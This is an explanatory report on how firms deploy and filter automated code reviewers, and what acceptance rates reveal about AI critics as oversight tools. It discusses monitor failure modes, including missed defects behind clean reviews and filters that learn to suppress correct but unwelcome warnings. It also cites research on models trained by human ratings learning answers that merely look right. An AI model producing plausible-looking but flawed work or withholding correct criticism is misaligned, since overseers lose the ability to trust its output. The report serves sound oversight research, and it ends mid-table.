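# What industrial use of automated code review shows about AI critics

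## Code review, automated reviewers and AI critics

In code review, developers read and comment on a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of a program. Most software firms and open-source projects do this routinely. For decades people did the reviewing, with some help from simple checking programs. In the 2020s language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to post review comments too. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026), the company's Copilot reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, a website where software projects keep and discuss their code.

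Software firms care about automated code review because they want to ship sound code quickly. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, want to know whether people can rely on AI critics to help check what other AI systems produce. AI critics are models that look for faults in work. Code review is one of the few settings where they already handle a large volume of real work, with a written record of how people responded.

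### From a change to a merge

A developer edits a program on a separate branch, a working copy that leaves the main codebase untouched. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a title and description that others must review before it joins the main codebase. Meta and Uber call this a diff, and Linux kernel developers, who send theirs by email, call it a patch.

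The author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers. Automated checks build the program and run its tests, often before any person looks at the change. The reviewers then read the changed lines and comment on particular ones, and the author replies or revises the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a round can end: the reviewers approve the change, reject it, or ask for revisions, which starts another round. Accepting a change into the main codebase is called "merging" it, or "landing" it among Meta's engineers.

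Code review takes a lot of labour at Google, which requires at least one other developer to review every change. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports about 20,000 changes there each workday. A later Google paper, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues, 2024), estimates that review takes thousands of developer-years per year at the company, even with much of the routine checking already automated.

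Comments on a proposed code change can come from teammates, the people responsible for that part of the code, rule-based programs, and automated reviewers, which use a language model to read the change and post comments on it. Machine comments usually appear in the same place as human ones. In Google's tool, the main visual difference is the background colour.

### What review is for

Finding defects is the reason developers most often give for reviewing code. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked it as their main reason. Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 review comments by topic. Only 14% concerned defects, and most of those were about small logical errors like a wrong condition. Another 29% proposed improvements that didn't change the program's behaviour, such as clearer code, better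 coding habits and the removal of unused lines.

The gap exists because finding defects requires understanding the change well, which is hard. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that finding defects demands a deeper understanding of the change than any other goal of review, and that understanding the change was their main difficulty. A reviewer can object to a confusing name after reading one line, but has to know about the other files in the codebase to spot that a change breaks one of them.

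Comments about clarity still have value, because other people will maintain the code for years. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand. Review also ensures that more than one person knows how each part works, and it stops anyone from changing the program unnoticed. If an automated reviewer replaced human ones, a team might know less about its own code, even if the automated reviewer caught bugs just as well.

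Human review is also a weak standard for judging how well automated reviewers find bugs. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were later approved. An automated reviewer that misses many bugs may therefore be no worse than the human reviewers it works with.

### How automated reviewers developed

The first automated reviewers were rule-based static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and search for patterns that someone has written down in advance, such as a misused date format. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes how Google ran one such tool, FindBugs, over its code every night in 2006 and listed the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but engineers rarely looked at the dashboard because it wasn't part of their usual work.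 Posting the results as comments during code review eventually worked much better, though false alarms made developers lose confidence in the first attempt. By January 2018 Google's later system, Tricorder, was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" on its findings more than 5,000 times a day, compared with 250 clicks on "Not useful".

Fixed rules cannot settle whether an explanatory note in the code is clear, or whether an old section has a good reason to break a naming convention. Google next trained a model on what human reviewers had written. Vijayvergiya and colleagues collected past review comments that linked to one of the company's guides to good practice, which gave them about 800,000 training examples. Their system, AutoCommenter, reads a source file and outputs a location, a link to the guideline broken there, and a confidence score. It reached all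 Google developers in October 2023. It could flag problems that mechanical rules could not, but only those covered by the written guidelines.

General-purpose language models removed that restriction, since a developer can show one a change and ask for a review in ordinary prose. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 99 papers, found a similar shift in research, from narrow tasks such as classifying or summarising a change to mostly asking a model to write the review itself.

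Most early attempts gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the model, like Microsoft's struggling reviewers, lacks the context it needs to judge whether the change is safe. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding context at OpenAI, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 identified many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could search the whole repository (the project's full store of code) and run programs, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms.

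An agent is a model that takes a series of steps and chooses which files to open or which tests to run. GitHub moved its reviewer to this design in early 2026, as *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) announced. Older methods are still in use. GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) describes a reviewer that combines a language model with two rule-based tools, CodeQL and ESLint. Increasingly, a machine also writes the change under review. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended its full agentic review to pull requests opened by Copilot's own coding agent.

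### Precision, recall and what a developer can see

Suppose a code change contains 10 defects and an automated reviewer posts 8 comments on it. Six comments each correctly identify a different defect. The other two are false positives, which report defects that do not exist. The reviewer misses the remaining four defects. Precision is the share of comments that are correct, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of defects that the reviewer reports, here 6 of 10, or 60%.

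| | Reviewer posts a comment | Reviewer posts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Defect present | 6 correct comments | 4 missed defects |
| No defect present | 2 false positives | sound code, rightly left alone |

The developer sees only the middle column, with its eight comments. After checking each one, the developer knows that two were wrong and can work out the precision, but not the recall, because nobody has a list of the 10 defects. The developer would see the same comments if the change had held only the 6 defects that the reviewer reported, for a recall of 100%, or if it had held 60, for a recall of 10%.

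GitHub's reviewer posts no comments in 29% of its reviews, and the company prefers this to comments that are false, trivial, repeated or off topic. Some of those changes presumably had nothing wrong with them, but others may have had faults that the reviewer missed, and the developer can't tell which from an empty review. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, when it is much weaker evidence than that.

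The same asymmetry affects how firms build these tools. A false positive immediately wastes a developer's time, and the developer can complain or switch the tool off. A missed defect may not surface for months, if ever, and few people will then trace it back to the tool. Users therefore press mostly for precision. The OpenAI team openly accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms and more trust from developers.

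Even the visible half is harder to measure than the example suggests, because someone has to decide which comments are correct. Google's static analysis teams counted a finding as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, and they asked that fewer than 10% of a check's findings during review fall into this class. A true warning therefore counts as false if the developer misunderstands it and does nothing, while a mistaken warning doesn't count as false if it happens to prompt the developer to tidy the code. This is a sensible standard for a tool that developers have to use, but it measures how useful the findings are to them more than whether the findings are true.

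Measuring recall also requires a set of changes whose defects are already known. Vijayvergiya and colleagues used past human comments to identify those defects, but explained why the comments are incomplete. A human reviewer may point out a problem once and expect the author to fix it throughout, may not know every guideline, or may choose to let something pass. When a model flags a real problem that the human didn't mention, the test counts the model's comment as wrong.

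### Why alignment researchers care

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate a model's answers, then pushing the model towards the kind of answer that rates well. This depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. If they cannot, a model might learn to give answers that look right but contain systematic flaws, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, where oversight means checking what an AI system does or produces so that people can correct it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess models' output reliably.

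The amount of code is already a problem for software review. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, and that coding agents have ended that. Houck (2026) cites figures from Meta in *What are code reviews even for?* showing that, over about a year, the amount of code in each change that a person merged rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now accounts for roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within a day is falling.

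Many organisations have responded by giving the checking to machines too. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. The exact figure deserves some caution because CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, sponsored the survey. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which reports a much larger survey at one multinational software company, found that 71% of developers had shifted their own reviewing towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, leaving more of the line-by-line checking to the tools.

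Well before this, alignment researchers had proposed using machines to help with checking. Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarise some aspect of a short text and to critique such summaries. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they had the critiques, which also helped with summaries that human writers had made misleading on purpose. The models were worse at saying what was wrong with an answer than at telling that it was flawed, and larger models showed no clear trend towards closing the gap. Trębacz and colleagues apply the idea to software, treating automated code review as an "output monitor", one safeguard among several.

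These proposals rest on two hopes. The first is that finding a fault is easier than producing faultless work. A developer or model writing a correct change has to get everything right, often after a long search among possible designs, while a critic can show that a change is wrong by finding a single case in which it fails. If this holds generally, a critic that is no more capable than the system it checks, and cheaper to run, could keep up with that system.

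The other hope is that people can verify a fault once somebody points it out, even one they would never have found alone. An example from McAleese and colleagues makes this plausible. A program should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks that each file's path begins with those characters. Many readers would miss the problem. But once a critic points out that another folder's name could begin with the same characters, anyone who knows a little programming can see that the check fails.

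In the terms of the worked example, the first hope is mostly about recall, the share of faults a critic can find. The second is about false positives. If people can check each comment, a wrong one takes some of their time but does not mislead them.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these hopes. Company records show how often developers act on machine comments across very large numbers of them, but include only the comments that a reviewer posted. Public discussions in open-source projects add the reasons developers give for accepting or dismissing a comment, and the Linux kernel's mailing lists allow a closer look at one demanding project. Surveys and experiments examine how machine reviews affect the people who read them. To count missed defects, researchers have to run automated reviewers on changes with known faults. Fewer studies track what goes wrong after code is merged, including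 code that no person reviewed.

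## How deployed reviewers produce and filter comments

A language model that reviews a code change usually produces more comments than a developer wants to read, and some of them are wrong. Firms that deploy automated reviewers therefore filter the comments in several steps before developers see them. This filtering also affects every figure that firms publish about how developers respond.

### Uber's pipeline

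The ride-hailing company Uber built its own reviewer, uReview, which by August 2025 was analysing more than 90% of the code changes its engineers merged. Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025), in *uReview*, describe two kinds of bad comment that Uber tries to filter out. Some report a problem the model invented, and others report a real problem that doesn't matter in that part of the program, such as slow code where speed is unimportant.

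Suppose an engineer submits a diff that edits a fare calculation file, a configuration file and a file generated by another program. uReview first drops the configuration and generated files, because comments on them are rarely useful. For the fare file, it builds a prompt with the changed code, nearby functions, class definitions and the list of libraries the file uses.

Three assistants then examine the file, each with its own prompt. The Standard Assistant looks for bugs, faulty logic and badly handled errors, and might report that the calculation crashes when a trip has no end time. The Best Practices Assistant checks the code against Uber's style rules. It might point out that the code stores a waiting time as a plain whole number, when Uber's guide for the Go programming language recommends a time library. A rule-based checker would have trouble catching this, because nothing in the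 syntax shows that the number represents a time. The AppSec Assistant looks for security holes.

uReview then uses another prompt to give each comment a confidence score. It discards comments that score below a threshold, which varies with the assistant, the programming language and the type of comment. In Uber's tests on code with known issues, the best results came from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet writing the comments and OpenAI's o4-mini-high grading them. Replacing only the grader with GPT-4.1 lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4.5 points.

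Next, uReview merges comments that make the same point. A classifier then labels each remaining comment by category, and uReview suppresses the categories that developers have valued least. Uber's developers gave poor ratings to comments on readability, style, minor logging changes and small speed improvements. If an assistant had also objected to a variable name in the fare file, uReview could easily drop that comment at this stage, even if it were right.

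The whole review takes a median of four minutes. Developers can mark each posted comment as useful or not useful. Uber adjusts the prompts, thresholds and filters based on these ratings and an automatic check of whether the final code still has the problem.

*Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026) describes a later version that can send a change to different comment generators depending on its risk and complexity. Some read one file at a time, a more thorough agent looks across several, and teams can add their own reviewers. The system still grades, merges and filters comments, because several generators may report the same bug. Ketkar said one of the team's biggest lessons was that the model doesn't detect its own mistakes and presents every review with complete confidence. A firm therefore needs something other than the model's confidence to decide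 which comments to trust.

### Other ways to check a comment

In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a system in which several agents search a change for bugs in parallel. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a verification step then checks the candidates against how the code actually behaves. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, which makes it much slower and more expensive than Uber's. Teams can also require more evidence, such as a file and line citation for any claim about what the code does.

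Cursor, which makes a coding tool, relied partly on repetition to filter its reviewer's comments. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on Cursor's user forum, quotes the company's description of an early version of the reviewer, Bugbot. Bugbot examined the same change in eight passes, with the edits in random order, and dropped any bug it found in only one pass. A validator model then checked the rest for false positives. Repetition is a reasonable test if invented problems vary from pass to pass, but it discards real bugs found only once and can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

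*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more lenient filter from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One agent explores the repository and writes comments. The filter then reads only the comments and the changed lines, and removes a comment only if those lines contradict it. If a comment depends on code in another file, the filter can't check it and leaves it in. If the filter's output is unreadable, every comment stays. This protects correct comments but lets through false claims about the rest of the codebase.

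*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trained to review code. RuleChecker looks for violations of 219 rules and comments on each one it finds. The rules cover problems ranging from infinite loops to spelling. ReviewFilter reads each comment and decides whether to keep it. The team added ReviewFilter because further training didn't stop RuleChecker from making things up. One of RuleChecker's comments recommended removing the underscore from the name "basicInfoInstantHome", which doesn't have one.

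Atlassian, which makes the project-management tool Jira, runs its reviewer's comments through two filters, described in *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026). First, a general-purpose model, GPT-4o mini, checks whether each comment is factually consistent with the code change. A much smaller model then predicts whether a developer will act on the comment. Atlassian trained this classifier on more than 50,000 of the reviewer's past comments, each labelled by whether it led to a code change. As Atlassian describes it, the classifier takes only the comment's text as input, not the code. It gives each comment a score from 0 to 1, and Atlassian chose the cut-off by comparing different values in live use.

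Tantithamthavorn and colleagues switched off each filter in turn and found that the factual check made little difference, while the classifier substantially increased how often the automated reviewer's comments matched those of human reviewers. But this test, like Google's tests of AutoCommenter, doesn't count a true comment as a success if no human made it.

### Improving the comments themselves

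A filter can raise precision but not recall, because it can't add comments about bugs that the first stage missed. To improve both, a firm has to improve the stage that writes the comments.

In tests at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that giving a reviewer repository access and code execution raised both precision and recall. They relied on human judgments of the model's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Missing context causes false alarms as well as missed bugs. For example, a reviewer that sees only one changed function may warn that an input could be empty when the calling code already prevents that. Training a model specifically for review helped further.

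ByteDance improved RuleChecker's precision and recall by choosing training examples that fit the company's written rules. With the same number of examples, precision rose from 17% to 57% and recall from 32% to 46%, before any filtering. The test cases came from the same set of rules, so the gains may be smaller on bugs that no rule describes.

Projects can also supply context in writing. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes how teams can give review rules to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of OpenAI's own rules protects the name of an internal message. Renaming the message looks harmless, and the program still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the message. In tests with known violations, Codex reported 98% of the problems it was required to report when it had the rules, and 58.3% in the baseline version. Broad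 instructions easily created noise, so Srikanth recommends a few narrow rules that each state a safe alternative.

### When a comment is worth posting

Even a well-informed reviewer will be unsure about many of its comments, so its makers have to decide how likely a comment must be to be right before they post it. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of a comment against its costs:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

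A correct comment prevents the harm the fault would have done if nobody had caught it. The developer has to check every comment, because that is the only way to find out whether it is right. A false alarm does further harm, for example by prompting a needless change. A comment is worth posting if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it and the risk of that further harm.

Some illustrative numbers, in minutes of work, show how this plays out. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. If the comment has probability p of being right, and the fault would cost S minutes, posting pays when

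p × S − 5 − (1 − p) × 10 > 0

which rearranges to p > 15 / (S + 10).

| Fault (illustrative) | Cost if nobody catches it | Posting pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| Style point | 2 minutes | never pays |
| Ordinary bug | 60 minutes | 21% |
| Severe fault | 6,000 minutes | 0.25% |

For the ordinary bug, the threshold is 15/70, or about 21%. For the style point, it is 15/12, or more than 100%, so no comment can reach it. Even if the comment is certainly right, the developer spends 5 minutes checking it to save 2. For the severe fault, which would take 100 hours to fix, the threshold is 15/6,010, or about 1 in 400.

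A single confidence threshold for all comments would therefore work badly. If a firm set it at 21%, it would discard a comment with a 5% chance of identifying the severe fault, even though posting that comment would save about 285 minutes on average. Uber's separate thresholds for different categories partly address this. Good evidence also lowers the threshold by making comments quicker to check. If an included test demonstrated the failure and cut checking time from 5 minutes to 1, the threshold for the ordinary bug would fall from 21% to 16%.

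Taken literally, though, the rule would justify more false warnings than any developer would tolerate. Only about one in 400 of the comments that barely passed the threshold for severe faults would be right, and the developer would stop reading long before reaching it. A false alarm wastes time and also makes the developer less likely to read the next comment carefully. If this second effect raised the harm of a false alarm from the equivalent of 10 lost minutes to 100, the threshold would rise to 66% for the ordinary bug and 1.7% for the severe fault.

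### Why firms give up recall

Firms that run these systems worry a lot that developers will stop reading the comments. Sun and colleagues found that ByteDance's developers tended to ignore review comments entirely when there were too many, and that inaccurate comments early on badly damaged trust. Roy Choudhary and colleagues reached the same conclusion at Uber. Trębacz and colleagues argue that users will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard however well it works technically.

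Giving up recall can even lead developers to fix more bugs. Suppose one reviewer reports 60% of bugs, but developers have grown tired of it and read only a fifth of its comments, so they see 12% of the bugs. If another reviewer reports only 40% but developers read four fifths of its comments, they see 32%.

In ByteDance's tests, adding ReviewFilter raised precision on code defects (which exclude style, speed and security problems) from 54% to 69% but cut recall from 44% to 34%. So the filter discarded correct comments on about 10 of every 100 known defects.

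ByteDance's team favoured precision again when it chose a version of ReviewFilter that gives its verdict before its reasons. This version had a precision of 77% and a recall of 69%, and took 1.7 seconds per comment. Another version, which reasoned before giving its verdict, had a higher recall of 82%, but its precision was 66% and it took 31 seconds per comment.

Li and colleagues' comparison of two systems running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much these choices can change a reviewer's output. The review command in Anthropic's Claude Code found 435 of 1,505 known issues, while Alibaba's system found 301. But only 7% of Claude Code's comments matched a known issue, against 34% of Alibaba's. The systems differ in more than their filters, and some unmatched comments may have been correct. Still, a developer using Claude Code would have had to read several times as many comments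 to find the extra 134 issues.

Some reviewers have an adjustable threshold for reporting problems. Trębacz and colleagues could shift the same model toward precision by telling it to report only the most critical and certain problems, or toward recall by telling it to share as many findings as possible. Anthropic's local review command has effort levels. The lowest reports only the findings in which the model is most confident, and higher levels cover more. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex posts only problems at its two highest priority levels on GitHub, but a team can get it to report typos in documentation by writing a rule that makes them high priority.

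Whether a deployed reviewer posts a comment therefore depends on a chosen threshold as well as its ability, so the more a firm filters, the less an empty review shows that the code is safe. If uReview posts no comments on Uber's fare file, the code may be sound, or the assistants may have missed a bug. An assistant may also have described a bug correctly in a comment that the grader scored too low or that fell into a category uReview suppresses.

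### Filters trained on developers' behaviour

A firm needs to know which comments are correct to set a threshold well, and finding out takes a lot of work. ByteDance has people check a sample of comments every day, usually no more than 10%. Many firms also learn from records of what developers did with each comment, which are much easier to collect.

Atlassian's classifier is the clearest case of a company using developers' feedback to improve its reviewer, but Uber also uses developers' ratings to decide which categories of comment to suppress, and Anthropic uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to tune its reviewer. Cursor's reviewer turns downvotes and replies into new instructions for itself (Zhao, *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*). *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports developers' feedback on 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer. It proposes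 a similar filter, in which small models trained on that feedback would predict which comments developers will reject and stop them from being posted.

Ignored comments are a poor measure of false positives, as with Google's "effective false positives", because developers often ignore correct comments. They may be in a hurry, plan to fix the problem later, or not have read the comment. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) examined about 518,000 merged pull requests that bots had reviewed, and found that 61% had no code changes after the bot's review and 75% had no later human comments. When inaction is this common, it is weak evidence that any particular comment was wrong. Yet Zhao treats every bug report that developers left unresolved in Bugbot's early months as a false positive.

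A filter trained on which comments developers act on could learn to drop correct warnings. Suppose a reviewer posts 100 correct comments about misspelled names and 100 about data races, in which two parts of a program interfere by changing the same data at once. Developers fix 90 of the misspellings, which takes seconds, but only 20 of the data races, because those require a redesign. A classifier trained on this record will learn that warnings about data races rarely lead to changes, and will give the next one a low score. If the filter then drops that warning, developers can't act on it, so there is no new evidence to correct the filter.

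Such a filter estimates the probability that a developer will act on a comment, but the posting rule requires the probability that the comment is correct. The filter also doesn't account for how much harm the fault would cause.

ByteDance's records suggest that the concern is realistic. Developers changed the flagged code after 32% of comments about spelling, but only 19% of comments about errors in algorithms or business logic. For SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on a database, the figure was 12%, probably only three of 26 comments. Some of the gap may be because comments about logic are more often wrong. Developers also ignored many comments about style, including 94% of those about variable naming conventions, so a filter trained on these records would also remove plenty of noise.

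Because ByteDance also measures correctness, it can tell when developers are ignoring a rule whose comments are usually right. If they ignore it consistently, the team considers retiring the rule. This makes sense for some rules. In one case, the reviewer correctly objected to a bare number, 100, in the code, but the developer disliked the comment because the fix wasn't worth making. But retiring a security rule for the same reason would remove correct warnings about serious faults. The share of comments followed by code changes would probably still rise, as it did when ByteDance began removing underperforming rules.

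Atlassian's classifier is even less able to separate unwelcome comments from wrong ones, because its input doesn't include the code. It worked about equally well after Atlassian switched the model writing the comments from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company presents as a sign of robustness. The same thing would happen if the classifier had mainly learned which topics and phrasings developers respond to. Saunders and colleagues worried that models trained on human ratings would learn to give answers that merely look right. A filter trained on acceptance could fail in a related way, by holding back criticism that people don't welcome.

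Firms have some protection against this. Uber also tests uReview on code with known issues, where a bug that the filter drops counts as a miss. Bugbot learns from human reviewers' comments about problems it failed to report. Both methods work only for bugs that people have already found. A firm could also post a small random sample of the comments its filter rejects to see how developers respond, though this would add some noise.

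Responses to comments may also become less informative as AI agents take over from developers. Bond said that an agent will readily fix 100 minor points on a pull request, a task that would frustrate a human engineer. An agent may also act on a mistaken comment, then have to undo the change after the next review. If firms counted those fixes as acceptance, their filters would learn from responses that involved no human judgement.

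## Acceptance rates reported by software firms

Firms that use automated reviewers mostly judge them by how developers respond to the comments. In the results that several firms have published, developers acted on or approved from about 27% to 84% of comments. Much of that range comes from differences in what each firm counted.

Most of the figures describe reviewers that firms built for themselves. Beko, a multinational maker of home appliances, instead adapted an open-source reviewer, and *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studies its use on three projects. Two smaller trials come from Chinese firms. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the telecoms company Huawei of a reviewer that looks for security flaws. *SGCR* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at HiThink Research of a reviewer that checks Java code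 against 140 rules written by experienced developers.

| Firm and date | Source | Scale | Event counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Trębacz and colleagues | Every pull request inside OpenAI | Comments that authors addressed with a code change | 52.7% |
| | | Over 100,000 outside pull requests a day | Positive reactions, among all reactions to comments | over 80% |
| Uber, August 2025 | Roy Choudhary and colleagues | Over 90% of about 65,000 diffs a week | Comments marked useful by engineers who interact with the tool | 75% |
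| | | | Comments that five repeat reviews of the final code did not reproduce | 65% |
| Anthropic, undated | Anthropic | Nearly every pull request at Anthropic | Pull requests that received substantive comments | 54%, up from 16% |
| | | | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | under 1% |
| Cursor, undated | Zhao | 50,310 public pull requests | Comments that a model judged addressed by the time of merging | 78% |
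| Atlassian, July 2025 | Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | One week, from a year with 54,000 comments | Comments whose lines changed, resolving the issue, in the next commit (saved set of edits) | 38.7% |
| Beko, 2024 | Cihan and colleagues | 1,408 comments | Comments that the author of the change labelled "Resolved" | 73.8% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | Sun and colleagues | Over 12,000 weekly users | Sampled comments that people judged correct | 75% at peak |
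| | | Code in the Go language | Comments seen by developers whose flagged lines later changed | 26.7% at peak |
| Huawei, 2025 | Peng and colleagues | One production line for one week | Security comments that developers accepted | 84% for C and C++, 71% for Java |
| HiThink Research, 2025 | Wang and colleagues | 279 comments on one project | Comments that developers implemented in the final commit | 42% |
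| Google, 2024 | Vijayvergiya and colleagues | 6,000 pairs of code versions | Estimated share of comments that authors resolved | about 40% |

The number of diffs at Uber is uncertain, because Roy Choudhary and colleagues give 65,000 as both the weekly and the monthly figure. A monthly total of 65,000 fits better with their statement that uReview processes more than 10,000 commits a week.

Anthropic's 54% is the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments, not an acceptance rate. The share is much higher than before the company introduced its reviewer, but it would have risen just as much if the new comments were wrong. It also depends on the size of the changes. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines.

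GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also reports mainly on what its reviewer posts. In GitHub's account of its first 60 million Copilot reviews, the average review had about 5.1 comments. GitHub tracks whether developers resolve the flagged issues before merging, but the account doesn't include how often they do. It gives only relative changes, such as a 6% improvement in positive feedback after a switch to a more advanced model.

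### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Firms that track both developers' reactions to review comments and the code changes that follow get very different numbers, since developers don't always act on comments they like or react to those they act on. At OpenAI, more than 80% of reactions were positive, but authors changed their code after only 52.7% of comments. The gap at ByteDance is wider. If its peak figures for correct comments and for changes to the flagged lines described the same comments, at least 48 of every 100 would have been correct but led to no change in those lines.

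Ratings also cover only a small share of comments. At Google, developers rated about 10% of the comments that AutoCommenter posted during code review. Over 80% of those ratings were positive, but that figure excludes the roughly 90% of comments that developers didn't rate. Vijayvergiya and colleagues, who report these results, estimate that developers resolved about 40% of all comments.

Google also checked whether the ratings were sound by asking fifteen developers from other teams to rate about 370 of the same comments without seeing the original feedback. They found 60% of the comments useful, while the original developers had found 54% useful. Google then suppressed comments linked to 17 guidelines that the raters had found unhelpful. If it had done so from the start, the original developers' figure would have been 66%. A firm can therefore raise its acceptance rate by dropping unpopular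 subjects, without improving its model.

Findings that engineers never marked are a particular problem for Anthropic's figure of under 1%, because the company divides the number marked incorrect by all findings, marked or not. If, for illustration, engineers judged 5% of all findings and marked 1% of the total as incorrect, then a fifth of the findings they judged would be marked incorrect. The low figure is still mildly encouraging, since a reviewer that was wrong most of the time would probably provoke more complaints. But an unmarked finding may still be wrong, and Anthropic doesn't report how many findings engineers confirmed.

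Acceptance also varies between teams that use the same tool. Huawei's reviewer did well in one production line. In a second, its acceptance rate was about 37% higher in relative terms than that of the tool it replaced, but still low. Peng and colleagues suggest this was because the second line's software was more complicated and specialised. At Beko, developers labelled 55% of comments "Resolved" on one project and 90% on another. A company-wide acceptance rate therefore depends partly on which teams used the reviewer most.

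These rates also count every comment equally, so a reviewer that catches a few serious faults could be worth more than one with twice its acceptance rate. One comment at Anthropic concerned a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users of a service from logging in. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they wouldn't have caught it alone. At ByteDance, by contrast, about a fifth of comments concerned unexplained numbers or text written directly into the code.

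Cursor has tried to compare six code review products by the same measure. According to Zhao, the company collected public pull requests the products had reviewed and had a language model judge whether developers had addressed each comment by the time of merging. The model judged that developers had addressed 78% of comments from Cursor's own Bugbot, 63% from Greptile, 49% from CodeRabbit, 47% from GitHub Copilot, 45% from Codex and 31% from Gemini Code Assist.

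This removes the difference in definitions, but the six products were reviewing different projects, and some projects' developers may accept comments more readily. Cursor had also spent months improving Bugbot by this very measure. Cursor's *Building a better Bugbot* describes about 40 major experiments that, after Bugbot left its test phase in 2025, raised the share of identified bugs that developers resolved from about 52% to over 70%. The number of resolved bugs per pull request more than doubled, so the rate didn't rise simply because Bugbot posted fewer comments. Still, a product tuned to one judge's verdicts has an advantage when the same judge ranks it against competitors.

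An acceptance rate is more informative when a firm compares two versions of a reviewer in the same setting. HiThink ran the same language model with and without its library of rules on one live Java project. Developers implemented 117 of 279 suggestions from the version with rules (42%), and 55 of 248 from the version without them (22%). The definition of acceptance, the project and the model were the same, so the gap is probably due to the rules. But the suggestions from the version with rules weren't necessarily correct more often, because developers may feel more obliged to comply when a comment cites a company rule.

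### Comparisons with human reviewers

Roy Choudhary and colleagues compare uReview with Uber's human reviewers using two percentages that measure different things. They claim that uReview performs significantly better because code authors address 65% of its comments and only 51% of human ones. Uber counts a uReview comment as addressed if repeat reviews of the final code no longer produce it, but counts a human comment only if the code's author both considered it a bug and addressed it in the same diff.

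Uber's definition is stricter because it counts only comments that developers treat as bugs and fix. Suppose human reviewers write 100 comments, and developers treat 51 as bugs and fix them, then act on another 20 that suggest clearer code. The reviewers would score 71% for comments addressed, but only 51% under Uber's definition. Human comments also include questions that developers can answer without changing the code, while uReview filters its comments to leave mainly the kinds that developers act on.

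Atlassian and ByteDance each used the same measure for human and automated reviewers, and at both companies human comments led to changes more often. In the week of Atlassian's comparison, developers resolved 44.45% of human comments and 38.7% of the automated reviewer's. At ByteDance, between 35% and 46% of the code flagged by human reviewers later changed, compared with a peak of 26.7% for the automated reviewer's comments on Go code.

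Even these comparisons do not cleanly test whose comments are better. A human reviewer can usually withhold approval until the code's author complies, so the author has a reason to act even on a doubtful comment. Atlassian's comparison also has a bias in the machine's favour. Its filter removes machine comments that seem unlikely to lead to a code change, and the company then measures success by how many of the remaining comments lead to one. The human comments were not filtered this way. Uber's claim to have overtaken human reviewers therefore has little support, though the gap at Atlassian was fairly small.

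### Faster reviews at Atlassian

Atlassian also wanted to know whether its reviewer saved people time. Between June 2024 and June 2025, it deployed the reviewer across more than 1,900 repositories, and the reviewer posted about two comments per pull request. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared pull requests with and without automated comments in the same group of repositories.

| Atlassian, January to July 2025 | With automated comments | Without |
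|---|---|---|
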